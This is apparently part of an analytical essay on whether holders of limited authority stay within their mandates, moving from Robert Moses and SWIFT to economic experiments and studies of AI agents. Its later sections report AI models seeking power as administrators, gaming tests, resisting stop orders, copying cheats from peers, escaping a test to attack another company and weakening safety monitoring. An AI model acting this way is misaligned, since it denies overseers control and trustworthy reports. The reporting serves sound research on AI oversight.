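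The contracts were not undone until thirty years after La Guardia read them, and it took a governor with an unusual connection to the bondholders' trustee to do it. Even then, the bridges did not return to their original purpose. Drivers still pay the tolls, and in 2025 the bridges and tunnels provided about $1.66 billion for mass transit, according to preliminary figures from the MTA. That was 64 per cent of what drivers paid. The first Triborough law did not allow this use of the money, though many New Yorkers would consider it better than building more highways.

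### SWIFT

Moses deliberately enlarged his own mandate, but SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, became a political instrument even though its managers had little wish for that. Banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law, mainly to replace slow and error-prone telex messages. It is a very narrow institution with few powers, and it neither holds deposits nor moves money.

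In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why traffic then concentrated in one hub. Each bank that joins a messaging network makes it more useful to the others, so competitors struggle. Governments with legal authority over the hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

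After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist funds. The public learned of this only in 2006. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after members of the US Congress threatened it with penalties for serving them and the European Union passed a law against doing so. It reconnected many of them after the nuclear agreement of 2015. In 2018, after the United States had left the agreement, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, although European governments were trying to keep trade with Iran open. Russian banks lost access from 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

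In March 2025 the power to exclude banks from SWIFT, a payment messaging system, became part of a bargain over a truce in the Black Sea. Russia and the United States had discussed the truce, and the Kremlin announced that it would take effect only after Rosselkhozbank, a state agricultural bank, had regained access to SWIFT. The European Union, whose law kept the bank out, refused to lift sanctions before Russian forces left Ukraine. In July 2025 the EU extended the measure beyond messaging by banning nearly all transactions with the listed Russian banks, and it added 22 more banks to the list.

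SWIFT describes itself as neutral and has always said that decisions about sanctions belong to governments. In that sense it has kept to its mandate. As with the debt administrations, the governments with authority over it put it to wider use. Similarly, if a guardian's software could only release or withhold a dividend, that limit would not bind a government that gained legal authority over the operator. That authority would become more valuable as more people depended on the payment. Widespread use of a payment system to enforce sanctions also gives the targets a reason to leave it, and Russia and China have both built up alternatives to SWIFT.

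### How ordinary special districts behave

Triborough and SWIFT are famous because they outgrew their original purposes, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. New York alone had about 640 public authorities, according to Randolph's *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool*, and most are little known. Nationally, the US Census Bureau counted 39,555 special districts in 2022, excluding school districts. Special districts are local governments set up to provide services such as fire protection, water, drainage, libraries or cemeteries. In the bureau's 2002 count, about nine in ten performed a single function.

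If single-purpose bodies commonly turned into general governments, the share would be much lower. The figure is an imperfect measure of drift because it does not follow each district from its founding, and because a district with one official function can use that function for other ends. Still, it suggests that a single-purpose district, such as a fire district, typically keeps its original function.

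Studies of special districts suggest that a body can keep to its subject for decades while taking a growing share of the money. In *The Political Economy of Special-Purpose Government* (1997), Kathryn Foster found that metropolitan areas that relied more heavily on special districts tended to spend more per person on the services those districts provided. Christopher Berry reached a similar conclusion in *Imperfect Union* (2009). Several districts often tax the same residents, and each considers only its own service, so the total tax bill rises. Few people vote in district elections, and those who do are often employees, heavy users or others with a stake in the service. Neither book measures how often districts exceed their legal powers. A guardian could also take a growing share of the money by interpreting the dividend ever more generously, without intervening in schools or foreign policy.

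Some districts do take on larger roles, and surplus revenue can again make this possible. The Salt River district in Arizona stored water and delivered it to landowners, and it sold electricity to subsidise the water. By the time the US Supreme Court considered its elections in *Ball v. James* (1981), it supplied power to hundreds of thousands of people, including much of Phoenix. Only landowners could vote for its directors, with votes in proportion to their acres, so most of the people who bought its electricity had no vote. The court allowed this by five votes to four because it regarded the district's purpose as narrow.

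Several conditions seem to keep ordinary districts to their purpose. Cities, counties and other districts usually perform the neighbouring tasks already, and have reason to object if a district tries to take them over. State law lists what a district may do, and a court can order it to stop without having to overpower it. Most districts have little money left over, and they cannot rewrite their own powers. Some of these conditions also applied to the early Roman dictators, who could be prosecuted soon after leaving office and worked beside officials who kept their posts. Triborough, by contrast, had a large surplus, a chairman who drafted the laws governing it, and contracts that made those laws hard to repeal.

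Where a mandate has stayed narrow, somebody else could usually overrule its holder. The precise wording didn't matter much. Sulla's mandate was vague, but Triborough's original one was quite specific, and Moses used a clause about refinancing to escape it. The designers of a dividend guardian could give it some of the same protections by sending any surplus to the citizens automatically, giving another body the sole right to amend the mandate, and leaving courts and police outside the guardian's control. But a fire district obeys a court order because the state is far stronger than it is, and a guardian has to be able to resist the state.

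### A promise to pause

If nobody can overrule the guardian, its restraint has to come from its own commitments. A recent case shows how such a commitment can fail without anyone acting in secret. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

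Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that a halt by Anthropic alone would not help anyone. The company had hoped its policy would encourage similar rules across the industry and in law, but this had happened only in part. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

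Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, saw value in more openness but worried that losing fixed thresholds could let danger grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic may well be right about what pausing alone would achieve. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise that lapses when rivals continue gives little protection when people would most want it. Anthropic had written the policy and could change it. Unlike Triborough's bondholders, no outsider had a contract that required their consent to changes.

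A guardian might reason in a similar way. Suppose it had promised never to interfere with the tax office, and a hostile government began using that office to cancel the dividend. The guardian could conclude, sincerely and perhaps correctly, that keeping its promise would defeat the purpose it was created for. Anthropic at least announced its change, so critics could respond and customers could leave. A guardian that expected resistance would have a reason to keep its decision secret until it controlled the tax office.

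## Experiments and incidents: do holders of limited authority stay within it?

Anthropic's dropped promise is a single case, and we can't know what Triborough would have done under a different chairman. Experiments involve tiny stakes compared with a national dividend, but they let researchers give the same limited authority to many people or AI systems, change one condition at a time, and count how often the holders exceed it.

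### An enforcer with no choices to make

Economists often study enforcement with a public-goods game. Each member of a small group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The pot grows and is shared equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing.

Andreoni and Gee ran such games with 192 people in groups of four in *Gun for hire* (2012). Each player had five tokens a round and earned $3 for each one kept. Each token contributed paid $2 to every member of the group, including the contributor. With a small fixed payment included, players earned $16 each if they all kept everything and $41 each if they all contributed everything. Over ten rounds without enforcement, players contributed an average of 1.56 tokens and earned an average of $23.82 per round.

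Some groups then played ten rounds with an enforcer, which the instructions called a computer-simulated administrator. It fined only the lowest contributor, and took just enough to leave that player $3 worse off than the second lowest. For example, if the four players gave 5, 5, 4 and 2 tokens, the last player had gained $6 by giving less than the third player, so the fine was $9. Since nobody wants to be lowest, everyone has a reason to give slightly more than the least generous of the others, until all four give everything and the enforcer fines nobody.

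Contributions rose to an average of 4.57 tokens and earnings to $37.28. In another version, the enforcer operated only if the four members together paid at least $2 for it. They paid enough in 85 per cent of rounds, and usually more than they had to. Players who could only fine one another contributed about as much, but punishment cost each of them $5.86 a round, compared with $1.35 in the groups that could hire the enforcer.

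The experiment is good evidence that people will pay for an impartial enforcer and obey it. It cannot show whether an enforcer would abuse its position, because this one was a formula with no other options. The enforcer's task was also easy, because counting tokens requires no judgement.

### A punisher who could exempt himself

Most experiments on punishment institutions have used automatic enforcers of this kind. Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, object that this leaves out the main difficulty, which is that some person has to hold the power. They put 384 people, mostly students, into 96 groups of four. In each group, one randomly chosen member had the sole power to punish for all 30 rounds.

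Each of the four players had 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned half a token to every member. If all four contributed everything, each earned 40 tokens. Punishing was free, so a punisher who forced the other three to contribute everything but kept his own tokens earned 50, while they each earned 30. Hoeft and Mill counted a fine as abuse if the person fined had contributed more than the punisher.

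Altogether, 83.3 per cent of punishers did this at least once. Hoeft and Mill varied how much the punisher could take and whether the others saw what each member had contributed:

| Tokens the punisher could take each round | Could the others see his contribution? | Abused at least once | Share of rounds with abuse, among those who abused | Average abuse, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 88% | 61% | 7.2 |
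| 30 | Yes | 83% | 53% | 5.8 |
| 120 | No | 83% | 77% | 8.5 |
| 120 | Yes | 79% | 45% | 4.0 |

The last column measures abuse as the gap between what the punisher gave and the largest contribution he still fined. Thirty tokens were just enough to make contributing everything as profitable for the other three as contributing nothing. With 120 tokens, the punisher could reduce the others' earnings to zero, so most of his power was more than he needed to make them contribute. When his contributions were hidden, this excess power made abuse grow faster, by about 0.17 tokens a round instead of 0.07, or about five tokens instead of two over 30 rounds.

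Openness reduced abuse by more than half among the stronger punishers, although the other players had no way to punish them in return. It had no clear effect on the weaker punishers. Each version of the game had only 24 punishers, so the difference between the two groups may not be reliable. If the stronger punishers held back out of shame or concern for their image, designers could not count on openness to restrain a machine in the same way.

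Nobody had told the punishers what their power was for, so they broke a norm of fairness rather than a written mandate. They probably knew the norm, since players in a similar game, including punishers, told the researchers that such punishment was inappropriate. A single abusive round is also a low threshold, but between 42 and 79 per cent of punishers, depending on the version, abused their power in more than ten rounds.

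The punishers still enforced reliably. Someone fined for a certain contribution had a 90 per cent chance of being fined for it again. Citizens who received every payment could overlook this kind of abuse, much as Triborough's bondholders overlooked what Moses did.

### What leaders did with more power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied how many people a leader could affect and how many options the leader had. Their first experiment used 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with followers, who could not respond. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to benefit the followers, or gain 50 points by taking a total of 60 from them. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 points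 by taking a total of 180.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The figures are the estimated chances that a leader would choose a harmful option. In Baldwin's terms, more followers widen the domain of power, and more options widen its scope. But both changes also altered the temptation. The fourth option was three times as profitable as the third. With three followers, the same total loss fell on more people, so each lost less and the leader may have felt less guilty. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of power on a leader's character from the effect of greater temptation. In either case, a guardian's designers should remove the most profitable abuses from what it can do.

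The second experiment comes closer to testing a commitment to self-restraint. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent chose the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then appointed 168 leaders, who made five decisions in each of three stages. At the second stage, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and at the third they received the more profitable harmful option.

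Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option beforehand, 47 per cent of those without extra power never used that option in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with extra power. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but the scores did not predict who would resist the effect of added power. Selecting an honest guardian might therefore give less protection than the guardian's early behaviour suggests.

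These leaders had expressed an opinion about good conduct, which is weaker than a promise, and they faced no penalty for ignoring it. Even so, more than half of those who gained no power did what they had said a responsible leader should not do.

### How much discretion explains

The use of a fixed rule rather than discretion may not explain the different results, because the games also differ in other ways, including who gains from the enforcement. Andreoni and Gee's program earned nothing, while Hoeft and Mill's punishers earned more by exempting themselves.

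Two earlier experiments that Hoeft and Mill discuss help to separate these explanations. In one, a new punisher was picked at random every round, so nobody could build up a system of contributions to exploit. In the other, the punisher stood outside the group and did not benefit from its contributions. Both punishers could choose whom to punish and paid for it with their own money. Cooperation improved in both cases. Discretion seems to do the most damage when its holder also has something to gain and keeps the position for a long time.

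A permanent AI guardian would keep its position indefinitely. It might not want private wealth, but it could still have something to gain because of instrumental convergence. Experiments on people cannot show how strongly an AI system would respond to that incentive.

### AI systems as administrators

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested this by giving AI models real authority over a small domain. Each model administered an isolated Linux computer under the principle of least privilege, which means using only the access a task requires. It received ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 steps for each, and wrote down its reasoning alongside every command.

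The researchers defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needed. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read the system's logs but not change them. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access without a password would count as seeking power. Other examples include copying itself to another server, hoarding computing capacity and deleting the record of its commands.

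Seven models did 400 tasks each, 2,800 in total. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. Others included a warning that somebody would review its work for shortcuts. Another AI model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The threat of termination did not increase the rate.

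| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Gaming the tests | Resisting a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.9% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 8.9% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The low figures in the first column are the best evidence here that AI systems can hold authority without constantly trying to extend it. Even these rates would matter in a permanent job, because if each task carried an independent 1.4 per cent risk, an administrator would have about a 76 per cent chance of exceeding its authority at least once in 100 tasks. However, most of the cases were minor, and none gave a model lasting control of anything.

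The highest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see the names of future tasks and sometimes began them without being asked, guessing from each name what the task required. Azarm and colleagues regard much of this as confusion rather than a strategy for gaining power. The distinction may matter little for a guardian, because an enforcer that mistakes a list of possible duties for permission to perform them has still exceeded its authority.

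Overreach was also more common in harder tasks. The models sought power in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of power-seeking partly because it gave up early, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks. A guardian that gave up so easily would stay within its mandate but let the government default. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75 to 81 per cent of its tasks with a power-seeking rate of about 1 per cent, which offers some hope that a guardian could do its job without overreaching.

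That model also refused to stop most often. While working, the models received a security alert telling them to abandon the task. The alert included a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 usually decided that an impostor had stolen the code, because the alert arrived in a user message rather than a system message. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resistance to termination. Counting them as power-seeking would have made the results look much worse.

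The refusals may have come from suspicion of an unexpected order rather than an attempt to keep power. Such suspicion is useful in an administrator, and a guardian would need it if its opponent might forge a command to stop. But a guardian that could not tell genuine orders from forged ones would either yield to the government or ignore the people entitled to correct it.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers checked only a sample of the tasks that the AI judge had cleared, then assumed it was right about all 2,749. They also tuned the judge to ignore some unnecessary use of administrator rights if it was standard practice. The judge caught all 40 runs in which the researchers told a model to seek power, but those cases were blatant, so this is weak evidence that it would catch subtle ones. All seven models are now well behind the leading systems.

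### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes newer models, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

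OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Models from the same company can evidently behave very differently, so a guardian's designers would have to retest it after every upgrade.

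None of this evidence measures the seizure of power. An agent that deletes another team's file to finish its work has gained no lasting control over anyone. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such behaviour is a warning about higher stakes. Research by Anthropic in August gives that argument some support. According to InternetUA, it found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

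The connection may not hold for every model. A model may cheat on a puzzle because it treats the shortcut as part of the game. Another may seek power openly, despite never cheating, because it interprets its task as requiring this. A low score is therefore more useful for ruling out careless guardians than for identifying safe ones.

### What written prohibitions achieve

The guardian's mandate would probably include a list of forbidden acts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well such lists work on 22 AI models. The models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 records to audit. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the models to solve each exercise legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

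Cheating fell from 33 per cent to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which were only a few sentences long. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a prohibition than before. Models also changed how they cheated, searching the web less and probing the computers that ran the test more often. A government could expect a guardian under pressure to change in a similar way, committing fewer of the acts its mandate forbids and more of those its drafters overlooked.

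A guardian's own account of its conduct would be poor evidence that it had complied. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating by five leading models in cybersecurity exercises. It caught every one of them, and only a minority owned up when questioned.

Using several AI systems to check one another might help, but it also creates a risk that cheating will spread among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record presented a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated.

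The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no record of others' attempts, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. These figures are evidence against judging a guardian made of many copies by tests of a single copy. They also suggest that supervisors should keep evidence of one copy's misconduct away from the others, which is hard to do if the copies are supposed to supervise each other.

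### Incidents outside the test

AI agents have also exceeded their authority in ways that affected outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Their goal was only a high score on one test, but they pursued it by attacking a company unrelated to their task.

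In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an AI evaluator, is more reassuring about how easily people can detect misconduct. It lists 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The evaluator also thinks these agents fell well short of the ability needed to keep an unauthorised copy running against a determined effort to shut it down.

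That last point would not hold for a guardian, which must be able to survive such an effort by a hostile government. Monitoring would still reveal misconduct, but whoever was watching might be unable to stop it.

Incident reports cannot show how often overreach occurs, because nobody knows how many tasks passed without incident. Companies also choose what to disclose, so a firm that publishes many cases may simply be more candid than one that publishes none.

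### Training an AI system to hold back

If written rules leave gaps, designers could try to train an AI system to behave well in cases the rules don't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older version of Anthropic's Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training older versions on Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behaved well, also helped.

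The more obvious method, training the model directly on cases like those in the test, worked less well. It improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits. A designer who trained a guardian on hundreds of simulated defaults might therefore get one that behaved perfectly in simulations but no better in real defaults. Teaching it why its power should be limited seems more promising, but it would also give the guardian the wider values that a single-purpose design was meant to avoid.

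Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote for his team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, even if in practice it often doesn't. Lindsey's judgement deserves more weight for a guardian, because a government's attempt to end the dividend would differ from anything in the guardian's training, and the designers could not correct the guardian afterwards if it was strong enough to resist them.

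A system's trained disposition can fail while its abilities remain, so designers might also remove some of those abilities. A guardian with both protections would be safer than one with only one of them, provided that a single flaw did not defeat both.

### Why small tests may mislead

The temptations in these experiments were slight. In Hoeft and Mill's game, a punisher who exempted himself from full contributions gained ten tokens, worth €3 only if that round was randomly selected for payment. Larger sums might make people greedier or more serious about their duties. The AI agents could gain only a passed test or a longer stay in a simulated job.

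The tasks were also short. Azarm and colleagues suggest that ten tasks of 25 steps may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and they recommend trials lasting days or weeks. Abuse grew over time in both human experiments that tracked it, so a brief test could easily miss a slow change in a guardian that would serve for generations.

Even a realistic test would need many trials. If a system behaves perfectly in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 flawless trials to conclude that a guardian would overreach in fewer than one default in 1,000. They would also have to assume that a real government would behave like the simulated ones, even though it would be looking for whatever the trials had missed.

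People in a laboratory know that researchers are watching them, and AI systems may also recognise a test. Azarm and colleagues made their test computers resemble real ones and searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. The measured rates would be too low if the model behaved better as a result, and could be too high if it treated the exercise as a harmless game.

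Bostrom warned about agents that cooperate only while it suits them. Such an agent would gain little from taking over a test computer that its operators could delete a minute later, so it would behave like one with no wish for power. To tell the two apart, testers would have to offer the agent a chance to take control that it believed was real, and they could do this safely only if the chance was fake.
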